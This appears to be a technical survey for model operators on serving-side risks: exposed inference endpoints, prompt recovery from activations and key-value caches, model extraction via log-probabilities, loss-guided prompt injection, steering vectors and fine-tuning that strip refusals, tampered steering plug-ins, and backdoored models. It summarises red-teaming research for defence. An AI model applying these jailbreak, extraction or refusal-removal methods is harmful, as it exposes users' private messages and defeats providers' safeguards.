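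NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) describes a successful attack on the company, which hosts open models. In November 2026, NEAR AI found that an intruder had used an SGLang flaw to run code on one of its inference servers and then reach other systems. The company confirmed that the intruder downloaded account details for about 100 users, along with chat histories, settings and logs from 18 AI agents. It said the intruder could also have watched users' requests on 8 November as the server processed them, but did not confirm that this happened.

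Some of those requests were in a confidential mode, which uses hardware to hide data from the operator and the host machine but did not protect against someone running code inside the protected software. NEAR AI fixed its own servers and reported the flaw to the SGLang project, but it did not say which endpoint the intruder used or whether the flaw was one of CERT/CC's six. The case shows that attackers have exploited an inference server in use, but not that they got in through a forgotten debugging endpoint.

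### Closing endpoints and checking the result

vLLM's developers consider a reverse proxy the most effective protection. This is a separate server that receives outside requests and passes on only those for addresses the operator has approved. An allowlist of this kind copes well with upgrades, because a new endpoint stays closed to outsiders until someone approves it. The operator should approve exact addresses, however. If she approves everything under `/v1`, she also lets through adapter loading wherever it is switched on.

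A proxy can't stop someone who can reach the inference server directly, so the operator also needs a firewall. The vLLM developers advise blocking all incoming connections except to the port that serves requests, and letting only trusted machines reach the internal ports. With a proxy in place, only the proxy should need access to the serving port. Neither measure stops an attack through an approved endpoint, such as one that exploits the flaw in SGLang's chat function. To prevent that, the operator has to patch the software or turn off the vulnerable feature.

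Xu and colleagues recommend that operators keep Ollama on a private network and require users to log in through an encrypted proxy. They expect action by software developers and hosting companies to achieve more than contacting operators one by one, because so many exposed addresses vanish within days. Ten hosting companies account for 47% of the measured exposure, weighted by how long each address stayed open. Those companies could detect open servers and warn the customers who rent them.

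An assessor can check these measures by trying every address in the inventory from each place an attacker might be, such as the public internet, a customer's account or another machine in the cluster. She tries each address with no key, with an invalid key and with an ordinary customer's key. Red Hat's *Chapter 12. Configuring API key authentication* lists the expected replies: 401 (unauthorized) for a missing key and 403 (forbidden) for an invalid one. A proxy with a strict allowlist should refuse any address off the list, even when the key is valid.

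Other replies are harder to interpret. A 404 (not found) may mean that the endpoint doesn't exist or that the server is hiding it. A 400 (bad request) usually means the server rejected the form of the request, so it is not proof of access control. She should also read the error text. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-73555 Detail* (2026), vLLM versions before 0.26.0 answered some malformed requests with the machine's username, file paths and Python version, even when the sender had no credentials.

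Calling `/pause` on a live service would cut off its users, so the assessor can instead call `/is_paused`, which belongs to the same unprotected group but only reports the current state. She can test endpoints that change or interrupt the model on an isolated copy of the service with identical settings. Besides closing any open endpoint she finds, the operator needs logs and integrity checks on the weights to find out whether somebody has already used it.

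## What reading a model's internals can reveal

Open endpoints on model servers can be a security risk even when they only return information. Activations can reveal what users wrote, log-probabilities can reveal parts of the model's design, and the numbers a fine-tuning service reports can help someone attack the model.

### Recovering prompts from activations

In *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025) tested engineers' traditional assumption that nobody could turn a deep layer's activations back into the prompt that produced them. They used six open models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters. They considered an outside auditor who examines activations for signs of errors or harmful requests, and a company that runs some of a model's layers on someone else's behalf. Both might receive activations legitimately, but either could quietly keep them and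 try to recover the prompts later.

The researchers used F1 to score each attempt to recover a prompt. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and is high only if most of the recovered tokens were in the prompt and most of the prompt's tokens were recovered. When the attacker knew Llama-3-8B's weights and saw the activations from its middle layer, attempts on the 25 longest prompts in a mental health dataset scored about 98. Attempts on long coding prompts scored 92 to 95, and an attempt on a 4,112-token medical prompt scored 87.

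The attack recovered none of Llama-3's long prompts word for word, but its mistakes did little to protect the users who wrote them. In one message about a family dispute, it returned "boyfriend" where the user had written "friend", but got most of the rest right. The attack was more successful on Qwen2.5-Coder, a model specialised for programming, where it recovered between half and two-thirds of the long coding prompts exactly.

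A larger model was not better protected against the attack either. At the same settings, the attack scored higher on Llama-3.3-70B than on the 8-billion-parameter model, though it took seven times as long and used ten times as much memory.

Dong and colleagues also compared activations with other channels on 479 short prompts to Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers:

| What the attacker saw | Prompts recovered exactly | F1 |
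|---|---|---|
| Activations, layer 2 | 52.6% | 88.2 |
| Activations, layer 8 | 48.2% | 82.6 |
| Activations, layer 24 | 27.4% | 75.3 |
| Activations, last layer | 4.0% | 56.0 |
| Logits | 25.4% | 75.2 |
| The model's written answer | 16.2% | 75.9 |

The 4% in this table reflects a weak attack on the last layer, so it doesn't show that the layer is safe. The model computes its logits from the last layer's activations, so those activations must contain at least as much information as the logits, yet the attack on them did far worse than the attack on the logits.

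Work on GPT-2, a much smaller and older model, supports this reading. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) recovered 97.5% of 10-token prompts exactly from GPT-2's last-layer activations, up from 66.9% with a narrower search, and concluded that these activations are as sensitive as the text. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect this: different prompts produce different activations. Its test on GPT-2 Small recovered every token of 100 prompts, each 20 tokens long. About ten of those prompts were random tokens, so the method wasn't just guessing plausible English.

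Recovering prompts from activations is harder for an attacker who doesn't know the weights. Dong and colleagues let this attacker run her own text through the model and see the resulting activations, which she used to train a second model to translate activations into text. On short instructions similar to her training text, she recovered 61% of prompts exactly from Llama-3.1-8B. On long coding prompts unlike her training text, she recovered nothing meaningful from that model, though the same approach reached an F1 of 60 on the 70-billion-parameter model. An auditor who knows roughly what a service's customers write about is therefore a more serious risk than one who doesn't.

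Altering the activations before sharing them did not help much. The researchers tried lower-precision weights, randomly deleted values and added noise. With at least 70% of the values deleted, the model scored close to the 25% expected from guessing on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice exam, yet the attacker's reconstructions still resembled the original prompts. Noise defeated the attack that relies on knowing the weights, but it defeated the trained translator only at levels that reduced the model to guessing. Dong and colleagues suggest running the whole model inside hardware-protected memory. The intrusion at NEAR AI showed that this doesn't stop someone who can run code inside the protected software.

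Most activations are discarded within moments, but servers routinely keep one kind longer. To generate each new token, a model needs values that its attention layers computed from earlier tokens, so the server saves these in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them. *Shadow in the Cache* (2025) reconstructed users' inputs from intercepted caches in three ways. According to *LLMs in Cloud* (2026), a survey of how companies run language models, the same researchers built a defence that reversibly scrambles the cached values. They report that it reduced the reconstructions to noise with little loss of speed or accuracy.

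An operator should therefore protect stored activations as carefully as stored prompts. An operator who deletes chat logs after 30 days but keeps the matching activations for a year still has the chats. Activations, including any copies given to researchers or auditors, need the same encryption, access list and deletion date as the prompts. If activations are stolen, the operator should treat the theft as a leak of customers' messages when deciding whom to notify.

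### Turning activations into readable text

Those attacks mostly used the activations for every token in a prompt. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, which its researchers used to trace Claude's unexpected changes of language, work from a single token's activation. They are meant for safety research, but they also show how much one activation can reveal about a user.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model they want to study. One copy, the verbalizer (AV), receives an activation $h$ and writes a description of it. The other, the reconstructor (AR), sees only the description and tries to rebuild $h$. Training rewards the pair for making this error small:

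$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \text{AR}(\text{AV}(h)) \rVert^2$$

The trained pairs for three Claude models explained 60% to 80% of the variation between activations, where always guessing the average activation would explain none and perfect reconstruction would explain all of it. The descriptions therefore capture much of what is in the activations. The formula does not require the text to be readable. To make it readable, the researchers first trained both copies on short texts by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be processing as it read a passage.

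The descriptions included traits of the user that the model could infer from the conversation, such as gender and occupation, and sometimes quoted the conversation word for word. In the language-switching cases, they showed that Claude Opus 4.6 had inferred a native language for the user well before it wrote anything in that language. In one case it had inferred Russian before the user mentioned vodka, and it still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne. These inferences rested on spurious cues. A person reading activations could thus find claims about a user that the user never wrote and that might be false.

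*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested such inferences on an open model, Qwen3-8B. The researchers asked the model to place blog authors in one of three age groups, identify which of nine native languages the writer of an English essay had, and say when a book was written. They worded each question 32 ways and gave the model either the text or descriptions of four to eight activations from it. For nearly every wording, the model answered more accurately from the descriptions. So for some traits, sharing the activations while hiding the text could make these inferences easier.

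Building an autoencoder takes a lot of computing power. Most of the training for one on the open model Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors. But Anthropic has released trained autoencoders for several popular open models, so a snoop may not need to build one. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) found that an autoencoder also works on lightly fine-tuned versions of its original model. Reconstruction was noticeably worse only for the largest model they tried. A company's small private changes to an open model may therefore not keep its activations unreadable.

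Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions often get the theme right but invent specifics, such as naming a Korean king who isn't mentioned in a passage about Korean history. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training in their tests. However, *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) found that unsupported details increased with training on the open models Qwen, Gemma and Apertus, and proposes a training method that limits the increase. Reading at scale is also slow, because each activation takes about 500 tokens to describe. An autoencoder therefore suits someone who has only a few activations and wants the gist, but the attacks in the previous section are better for recovering a user's exact words.

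### What log-probabilities reveal about the model

Log-probabilities are computed at the model's final step, and customers have often been able to get them on request. In early 2024, this access was enough to extract part of several commercial models.

The matrix $W_U$ turns a list of a few thousand numbers into scores for a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000 tokens. The length of that list is the model's internal width, which tends to increase with its total number of weights. The scores can vary in only that many independent ways, so someone who collects enough sets of scores can calculate the width.

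Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, obtained OpenAI's permission to try this on five of its models:

| OpenAI model | Internal width | Cost to find the width | Cost to recover the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
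| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. The researchers deleted the data they had collected.

The final layer is a small part of a model. In Llama-2-7B, it holds about 131 million of the 6.7 billion weights, or 2%. The attack also recovers the layer only up to an unknown linear transformation, so the stolen weights can't be used directly in another model. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach deeper layers and no immediate practical use for the layer they recovered. Their result mattered because it was the first attack to extract precise information about a commercial language model's internals through its public interface, and because it cost so little.

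The attack relied on logit bias, a setting that lets a customer raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. It cost about a tenth as much when the service also offered log-probabilities. Both features had legitimate uses, and the researchers suggested that providers could keep both but refuse requests that combined them. OpenAI and Google changed their services after receiving the report, either blocking the attack or making it more expensive.

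A later paper, *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025), gives a method that uses the same outputs to recover further parameters of the output layer, including some that belong to the normalisation step before $W_U$. The method needs log-probabilities for the entire vocabulary, but *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026) notes that common services return at most 20 per token.

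Returning probabilities for only the top 20 tokens hides little when the model is confident. *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (2026) calculates how much uncertainty remains. Suppose the 20 returned tokens have a total probability of 0.98. The other tokens share the remaining 0.02, so any two full sets of probabilities consistent with the response can differ by at most 0.02 in total variation (half the sum of the absolute differences between them). Someone training a cheaper copy of the model would miss very little. When the model is unsure and its top 20 tokens total 0.6, the possible difference grows to 0.4.

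Log-probabilities can expose text as well. Companies often put a hidden system message before a customer's prompt to tell the model how to behave. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir and Finlayson, 2025) describes a method that recovered the exact hidden prompt 2 to 3.5 times as often as earlier methods, raising the rate on one test set from 17% to 60%. The method also performed well on system messages, which are harder to recover.

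OpenAI now offers log-probabilities on fewer models. The forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes an error message from the GPT-5 series that reasoning models do not support them. In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer reported in January 2026 that both models still returned log-probabilities with reasoning switched off. Neither thread gives a security reason for the restriction, so it may be unrelated to these attacks. Outside evaluators may still get log-probabilities under special agreements, and Charnock and colleagues list leaking a model's width among the risks of such access.

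### Training loss as help for an attacker

A fine-tuning service usually reports the training loss, which sums up the model's errors on the customer's examples. *Fun-tuning* (Labunets, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) showed that attackers could use the loss from Google's Gemini service to write better prompt injections. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material that a model processes for a user, such as a web page or an email, to make the model do what the attacker wants.

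The researchers took 40 hidden instructions from Purple Llama, a public security benchmark, and improved each with the help of the reported loss. As a control, they repeated the process with random numbers in place of the loss:

| Attack success rate | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 27.5% | 42.5% |
| Improved using random numbers | 43.8% | 61.3% |
| Improved using the reported loss | 65.3% | 82.0% |

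The control is the fairer comparison because the process made many versions of each instruction and counted the best one, which would raise the success rate even if the loss were useless. Compared with the control, using the loss raised the success rate by about 21 percentage points on each model, a little over half of the total improvement. The attack cost less than $10 in all but took about 15 hours per instruction on Gemini 1.0 Pro and 60 on Gemini 1.5 Flash. It mostly failed when the hidden instruction was meant to send the user to a fake password page.

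An attacker needs only her own developer account, but the injections work on the ordinary model that everyone else uses, so the risk falls on those users rather than on people with privileged access. Google would have had trouble spotting her because, according to Labunets and colleagues, her training jobs look the same as legitimate ones.

The researchers reported their findings to Google on 18 November 2024. In early April 2025, Google limited some of the training settings customers could choose and required at least four examples in each batch, so that customers could no longer match a reported loss to a single input. Customers can still use the reported loss to check whether training is working, which is their main use for it.

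According to Google's *Fine-tuning with the Gemini API* (2025), the Gemini API had no model left that customers could fine-tune after Google retired Gemini 1.5 Flash in May 2025. Google kept fine-tuning on Vertex AI, its platform for businesses, which Labunets and colleagues did not test. Both of the models they attacked are several generations old, so the reported percentages are weak evidence about current models. The underlying problem could recur on any service that reports precise losses for individual examples.

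### Ranking the read channels

Researchers demonstrated the log-probability and training-loss attacks on commercial services with ordinary customer access. The prompt-recovery attacks were tested on open models that the researchers ran themselves, using public data, and Dong and colleagues attacked no live service. Anthropic used autoencoders to find readable information about users in the activations of commercial Claude models, but it had access to those activations as the models' developer.

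The ranking below depends mostly on how sensitive and complete the exposed material was, and less on whether the target was a commercial service. It leaves out channels that return the model's weights, such as the SGLang flaw that let strangers extract a whole model, because those obviously expose the most.

| Rank | Channel | What researchers have exposed | Where they showed it |
|---|---|---|---|
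| 1 | Activations, including key-value caches | Nearly complete prompts of up to 4,112 tokens; inferred traits of users | Prompts on open models of up to 70 billion parameters; traits on Claude models, by their developer |
| 2 | Log-probabilities | Internal width and final layer; hidden prompts | Width on five OpenAI models in 2024; hidden prompts on research test sets |
| 3 | Gradients | Training text of up to 512 tokens | Models of up to 7 billion parameters |
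| 4 | Reported training loss | Prompt injections that succeeded about 21 points more often | Two Gemini models, before Google's fix |

The entry for gradients comes from earlier attacks that Dong and colleagues review, which target systems where several parties train a model together and share gradients. Gradients rank below log-probabilities because far fewer outsiders receive them.

Activations are the first priority for an operator. Counting only attacks on commercial services would be a poor guide, because it would put log-probabilities first and leave out activations, apart from what Anthropic read in its own models. Outsiders haven't recovered prompts from a commercial model's activations partly because providers seldom share them, and the results on open models give no reason to think a commercial model's activations would be harder to read once someone had them. The priority is even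 clearer for anyone running an open model, because its width and final layer are already public.

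## What steering access can do in the wrong hands

Unlike the read channels, steering can weaken a model's safety training, even without a clever prompt. The risk depends on who picks the steering vector and why. A customer of a hosted model may deliberately steer it to get answers it would otherwise refuse. An operator may steer for a harmless reason, such as tidier formatting, and weaken the model's refusals without noticing. An operator may also unknowingly install a vector that a stranger has tampered with.

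### Customers who steer on purpose

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *The Rogue Scalpel*, measured how often steering makes a model comply with requests it normally refuses. They tested open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, from the Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Falcon3 and FalconH1 families, on the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, a public test set. Without steering, the models refused every request. Another language model judged the answers and counted incoherent ones as safe, so a steering vector that only made the answers incoherent did not raise the measured compliance rate.

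*The Rogue Scalpel* first tested steering in random directions, which represent no concept. This steering raised harmful compliance from 0% to between 1% and 13%, depending on the model and the request. An earlier version of the paper gave 2% to 27%, and those figures still circulate, but the latest version and the ICLR 2026 conference listing give the lower range.

The researchers also tried vectors that stand for recognisable concepts. They took these from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits a model's activations into many separate features, most of which people can label. In a test on a single request, features succeeded 1 to 4 percentage points more often than random directions of the same strength. Across all 100 requests, the paper's main text reports a 4.6% success rate for both kinds of vector on Llama-3.1-8B, so features were not clearly more dangerous. The rate varied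 much more with the subject of the request, from 0.1% for economic harm to 13% for fraud.

Of 1,000 features used for steering, 817 got the model to answer at least one of 100 harmful requests, and 353 got it to answer at least five. (A figure caption gives 668 for the second number.) The most effective feature worked on 35 requests and was labeled as relating to modal verbs that express possibility. A feature that worked on one kind of harmful request usually failed on others. A provider therefore can't find the dangerous features by reading their labels or by trying each one on a few requests.

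The 4.6% is an average over vectors, and a determined customer can keep trying new ones. Korznikov and colleagues combined random vectors into a single one that worked on many requests, which raised compliance about fourfold on average. Compliance reached 50.4% on Llama-3.1-70B and 63.4% on Falcon3-7B, but fell on Qwen2.5-32B. The researchers needed only to steer the model and read its answers, which a hosted steering service lets customers do, and did not need weights, gradients or log-probabilities.

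They also tested one feature on Goodfire's public interface for steering Llama-3.1-8B. With the default settings, a feature labelled "brand identity" led the model to answer harmful requests. In one case, the model said it would not help and then did. The paper gives examples but no success rate, so the test shows that the problem can occur on a real service, but not how often.

*Our Approach to Safety* describes how Goodfire removed features associated with dangerous content, explicit material and malicious behaviour, and filtered inputs and outputs. Safety researchers could apply to use the removed features. Removing features with harmful labels does not stop someone from steering with one labelled "brand identity". An output filter is a better defence in principle, because it checks the answer regardless of how the model produced it, but Goodfire's filter did not catch these answers.

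A cap on steering strength would also help. On one harmful request, steering with features made Llama-3.1-8B comply 1% of the time at a moderate strength and 0.2% at a lower one, while steering with random vectors reached 18% at the highest strength. But Korznikov and colleagues measured 4.6% compliance across all 100 requests at the same moderate strength, so a cap at that level would leave much of the risk.

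Steering can also bring out personal information that a model memorised in training. In *PII Jailbreaking in LLMs via Activation Steering Reveals Personal Information Leakage*, Nakka, Jiang and colleagues (2025) steered three models to answer sensitive questions about people, such as the sexual orientation of public figures. The models disclosed an answer, true or not, at least 80% of the time, and the researchers report real personal information in several of the answers. They chose where to steer by reading the models' internals, which would be harder for a customer who can only pick from a menu of features.

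### Operators who weaken a model by accident

An operator's own steering can help an attacker who has no steering access. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) tested this on Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B. Using only harmless examples, they built two steering vectors that an operator might want. One reduced needless refusals, and the other made the model write valid JSON, a structured format that other programs can read, more often. On Gemma-7B, refusals of harmless requests fell from 18% to 1%, and the share of valid JSON rose from 69% to 81%.

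Both vectors also weakened the models' safeguards. The researchers sent the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench without rewording them. The compliance vector, which was meant to reduce refusals, raised the attack success rate on Llama-3-8B from 2% to 38.5%. The JSON vector has nothing to do with safety, yet it raised the rate on Llama-2-7B from 0% to 11.5%.

The researchers then ran three automated attacks that reword a harmful request, using the model's replies as feedback. The attacker in these tests could only send text and read the answers:

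| Attack on Llama-2-7B | Harmful requests | No steering | Compliance vector | JSON vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoP | 400 | 77% | 95% | 88.75% |
| PAIR | 50 | 10% | 20% | 14% |
| TAP | 50 | 20% | 34% | 26% |

The PAIR and TAP results are weak evidence by themselves, because the JSON vector's effect on PAIR was two extra requests out of 50. The CoP test was eight times larger, and its result was in the same direction. The abstract of *Steering Externalities* for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, also reports the finding for truthfulness and reasoning vectors.

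Xiong and colleagues think steering weakens a model's refusals in the first few words of an answer. Safety training mostly affects how an answer opens, and a model that starts with an apology tends to continue refusing. Their steering vectors changed the next-token probabilities most at the opening, making a refusal less likely there. Once the model has started to help, it tends to continue.

In the same study, steering also appeared to move the activations for harmful requests towards those for harmless ones. On a two-dimensional map of the activations, about 60% of the steered harmful requests landed on the harmless side. This evidence is suggestive at best, because reducing thousands of dimensions to two can distort the distances between points.

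Steering can make a model refuse more as well as less. Li, Fastowski and colleagues tested steering vectors for traits such as sycophancy and openness on six models with between 3 and 32 billion parameters (*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Findings of ACL 2026). They report that steering raised the attack success rate by up to 57% and lowered it by up to 50%. These figures are percentage points, because the paper subtracts the unsteered rate from the steered one. A 57-point rise would mean that an attack that succeeds 20% of the time without steering succeeds 77% of the time with it.

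The biggest changes came when the researchers combined steering with simple, well-known attack prompts. On plain harmful requests, steering usually changed the share a model answered by less than 15 percentage points, but there were exceptions. Qwen2.5-14B answered 4% of these requests without steering and 42% when steered towards self-awareness. Adding a simple attack raised that to 80%.

A trait's name does not reliably predict how steering toward it affects safety. Vectors for sycophancy and openness generally made the models easier to attack, but vectors for coordinating with other AI systems and for opposing LGBTQ rights made them harder to attack. The vector for opposing LGBTQ rights also made Qwen models refuse many more harmless requests, so a lower attack success rate is not always an improvement.

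### Overlap with the refusal direction

Li and colleagues explain these effects by geometry. They calculated a refusal direction, $r$, for each model from the difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless requests. Pushing a model along $r$ makes it more likely to refuse. They then measured how far each steering vector $v$ points the same way, using cosine similarity:

$$\cos(v, r) = \frac{v \cdot r}{\lVert v \rVert \, \lVert r \rVert}$$

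The result is 1 if the two point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Vectors with negative values tended to make attacks easier. In five of the six models, this number accounted for at least 85% of the variation in how strongly different vectors affected one of the attacks, but it accounted for almost none in the smallest model, Qwen2.5-3B.

If the overlap causes the damage, removing it should repair the vector. Defenders can do this by subtracting the part of $v$ that lies along the refusal direction, where $\hat{r}$ is $r$ scaled to length 1:

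$$v_{\perp} = v - (v \cdot \hat{r})\,\hat{r}$$

For example, let the refusal direction be $\hat{r} = (0, 1)$ and let $v = (0.8, -0.6)$. Their cosine is −0.6, so adding $v$ would suppress refusals. Subtracting $-0.6\,\hat{r}$ from $v$ removes its push along the refusal direction and leaves the rest of the vector, $v_{\perp} = (0.8, 0)$.

When Li and colleagues tried this, the vectors' effect on attack success shrank by only about 15% to 25% in the five larger models and by 11% in the smallest. For Qwen2.5-14B under one attack, the average change in attack success fell from 20.6 points to 17.4. Overlap therefore helps predict which trait vectors are dangerous, but it explains only a small part of their effect. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal depends on more than one direction, or that later layers rebuild the part the defender removed.

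Korznikov and colleagues found almost no overlap between their harmful features and a known refusal direction. They tested autoencoder features, not trait vectors, so the two results can both be right, but a cosine near zero does not prove that a vector is safe. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) also concludes that removing one known direction is not enough. However, its results suggest that the part of a vector that weakens safety can be separated from the part that produces the intended effect, which is encouraging for the general approach.

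For now, testing a steering vector is a more reliable way to judge its safety than analyzing its geometry. Xiong and colleagues recommend that operators treat a steering vector like a software patch and run safety tests with and without it, including automated attacks. Operators should repeat the tests whenever they change the vector, the layer or the strength. In the researchers' early results, vectors built from a mixture of harmless and harmful requests weakened the safeguards less than the ordinary compliance vector did.

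### Vectors from strangers

Many operators will use vectors that other people have already published instead of building their own. *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) describes how people share them. Some upload ready-made vectors for models such as Llama 3 and Mistral-Large to Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and datasets. A user of llama.cpp can apply a downloaded vector with a single command-line option. Others share the pairs of example texts from which a user can calculate a vector. The paper notes that this sharing is still small in scale compared with the sharing of whole models.

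Researchers tested whether an attacker could tamper with the example texts used to build a steering vector so that the vector still worked as advertised but also suppressed refusals. The attacker had full access to a copy of the open model and changed 4% to 6% of the tokens in the examples, mostly by swapping words for near-synonyms. The tests used Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, with vectors meant to make the model write in Spanish, French, lower case or bold.

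With the tampered vectors, the models answered between 20% and 55% of harmful requests, 19 to 51 percentage points more than with the untampered versions. On harmless requests, the tampered vectors usually produced the advertised behavior about as well as the originals. The exception was lower-case writing on Gemma-2-2B, where even the original vector barely worked.

Several sensible precautions would not have caught the tampering. A user who recalculated the vector from the published examples would get an exact match, because the problem is in the examples. Most of the examples would look natural to her if she read them. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to look for harmful or altered texts, it flagged only 17 of 960. In a quick trial on ordinary requests, the vector would work as promised.

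Removing the refusal direction worked much better here than it did for Li and colleagues. On average, it closed about 82% of the gap in attack success rate between the tampered and untampered vectors, and the vectors still did their advertised jobs. Suppose the attack success rate is 5% with an untampered vector and 55% with a tampered one. Closing 82% of that 50-point gap would lower the tampered vector's rate by 41 points, so the model would still answer 14% of harmful requests.

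The defence worked well because the tampering turns the vector against the refusal direction. Ordinary trait vectors seem to weaken safety in other ways too, which subtracting one direction does not fix. An attacker who knows about the defence could try to keep the overlap small, but when the researchers tried this on their most successful Llama case, it regained at most 9% of the gap. They tested only tampering meant to suppress refusals.

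*Steering for Safety, Hijacking for Profit* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a malicious steering plug-in that makes a model refuse harmful requests more reliably while also promoting a chosen brand. With Coca-Cola as the brand, the plug-in raised Llama-3.1-8B's "attack success rate", the share of neutral shopping questions it answered by mentioning the brand, from 26.7% to 97.8%. It also raised the model's refusals of unsafe requests from 84% to 98%.

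An operator who tested this plug-in only on harmful requests would conclude that it improved the model. To notice the added brand mentions, she would also have to compare the model's ordinary answers with and without the plug-in, on the subjects her users ask about. The effect varied across the five models and six brands, but even in the weakest case the plug-in raised the share of answers mentioning the brand from 24% to 62%.

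Yan and colleagues also audited eight open-source libraries for creating, sharing or applying steering vectors. None checked a digital signature or a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. All eight let a plug-in read and change the activations at any layer, and none monitored what it did. In four libraries, loading a file could run code hidden inside it. This is a much bigger problem than a badly steered model, because the code could copy data or change other software on the server.

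Operators can avoid that last problem by using file formats that hold only numbers, such as llama.cpp's. Signatures and hashes would show who published a vector and whether anyone has altered it since, but not whether the publisher was honest. An operator is safer calculating her own vector from examples she wrote, though the JSON results show that she still has to test it. Yan and colleagues also propose suppressing unusual changes to activations while the model runs, which cut their plug-in's success rate by 80% in the configuration they tested.

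### Whether results on open models matter

One objection is that these experiments used open models, many with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and people who hold an open model can remove its safeguards anyway. They may also be able to download a version with the safeguards already removed. In *Ghost Hunt*, a November 2026 post, Harabor, Ye and colleagues count over 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, meaning someone has removed the refusal direction. People have downloaded some of these models millions of times.

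The objection is mostly right at the moment for customers who steer on purpose. Goodfire named Rakuten, Apollo Research and Haize Labs among the early users of its steering service, but the service ran on open models. Goodfire has also closed it to the public, deprecating its demonstration and programming interface in February 2026, according to a notice on the company's *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering*. In June 2026, Aidakhmetov and colleagues still listed the service as their only commercial example. Anthropic's trial was open only to selected developers.

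Public steering of hosted models appears to be rare in 2026, and none of these studies steered a closed-weight model. The risk would be greater if a provider offered steering on a powerful closed model, because its customers would gain something they could not get by downloading an abliterated open model. A company that hosts an open model could also offer steering unintentionally by installing a plug-in, such as vLLM Hook, that accepts steering settings from individual requests.

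The objection that an operator could remove the safeguards anyway is much weaker when she accidentally weakens them by steering or installs a tampered vector, because she wants them to work. A stranger who only wants harmful text has easier ways to get it than attacking her service. The main victims are the operator, whose product gives harmful answers under her name, and users who receive secretly biased advice and can't inspect the vector or switch it off.

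The evidence doesn't suggest that larger models are safer. Li and colleagues found that steering changed attack success more in the larger Qwen models than in the smallest one. Korznikov and colleagues got one of their better results on a 70-billion-parameter model, although their combined vector failed on a 32-billion-parameter one. Neither study provides much evidence about the strongest commercial models, which are newer and often have separate filters around them.

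### Steering as a repair

If steering can switch off refusals, an operator might hope to use it to switch off something harmful, such as a backdoor, which is a behaviour that someone has trained into a model and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Harabor, Ye and their co-authors tested whether a person who downloads a suspect model could disable a backdoor by steering. They used 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters.

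Steering did not dependably disable the backdoor. One direction, built from six questions that Anthropic had used in earlier research on detecting backdoored models, did no better than random directions. No single vector disabled the backdoor across a whole family of models without also breaking them. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but someone who has just downloaded a model wouldn't know the trigger. Replacing the model with a copy from its original developer is a safer remedy.

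Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage that steering does to a model's written answers. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov and colleagues chose a steering strength at which Llama-3.1-8B lost less than 1% of its accuracy on one such test, MMLU, and took this as a sign that the model's general abilities were intact. Its written answers may have suffered more. An operator who checks a new vector should therefore read a sample of full answers as well as the test scores.

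## What fine-tuning access can do and how providers defend it

Fine-tuning changes a model more permanently than steering does, and customers of a hosted service can do it without seeing the model's weights or activations. A customer uploads example conversations, the provider trains a version of its model on them, and the customer sends prompts to that version. OpenAI's *model optimization* guide gives ordinary reasons to do this: teaching a model with more examples than would fit in a prompt, saving money by using shorter prompts, or training a small model for a task where a large one would cost too much.

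*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) showed that the same service could remove a model's safeguards. The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's open model Llama-2-Chat. Their policy brief for Stanford HAI, *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), reports that training on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than $0.20, was enough to make GPT-3.5 Turbo answer a wide range of harmful requests, including some for things the examples had not covered. The researchers concluded that the training had removed a general habit of refusing and had not taught the model anything new.

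Fine-tuning both models on popular datasets with nothing harmful in them also weakened the safeguards, though by less. A customer can therefore weaken a model's safety training without meaning to, and a provider that looks only for bad intentions will miss the damage.

Both of those models are old, and providers have added checks since. A provider can step in at five points in a fine-tuning job:

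| Checkpoint | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Customer screening | Banned customers; people unwilling to identify themselves | Approved customers who mean harm; honest customers who weaken a model by accident |
| Data filter | Openly harmful examples | Harm hidden in ordinary-looking data; harmless data that weakens refusals |
| Training | Changes of the kind the defence was built to resist | Longer or different training |
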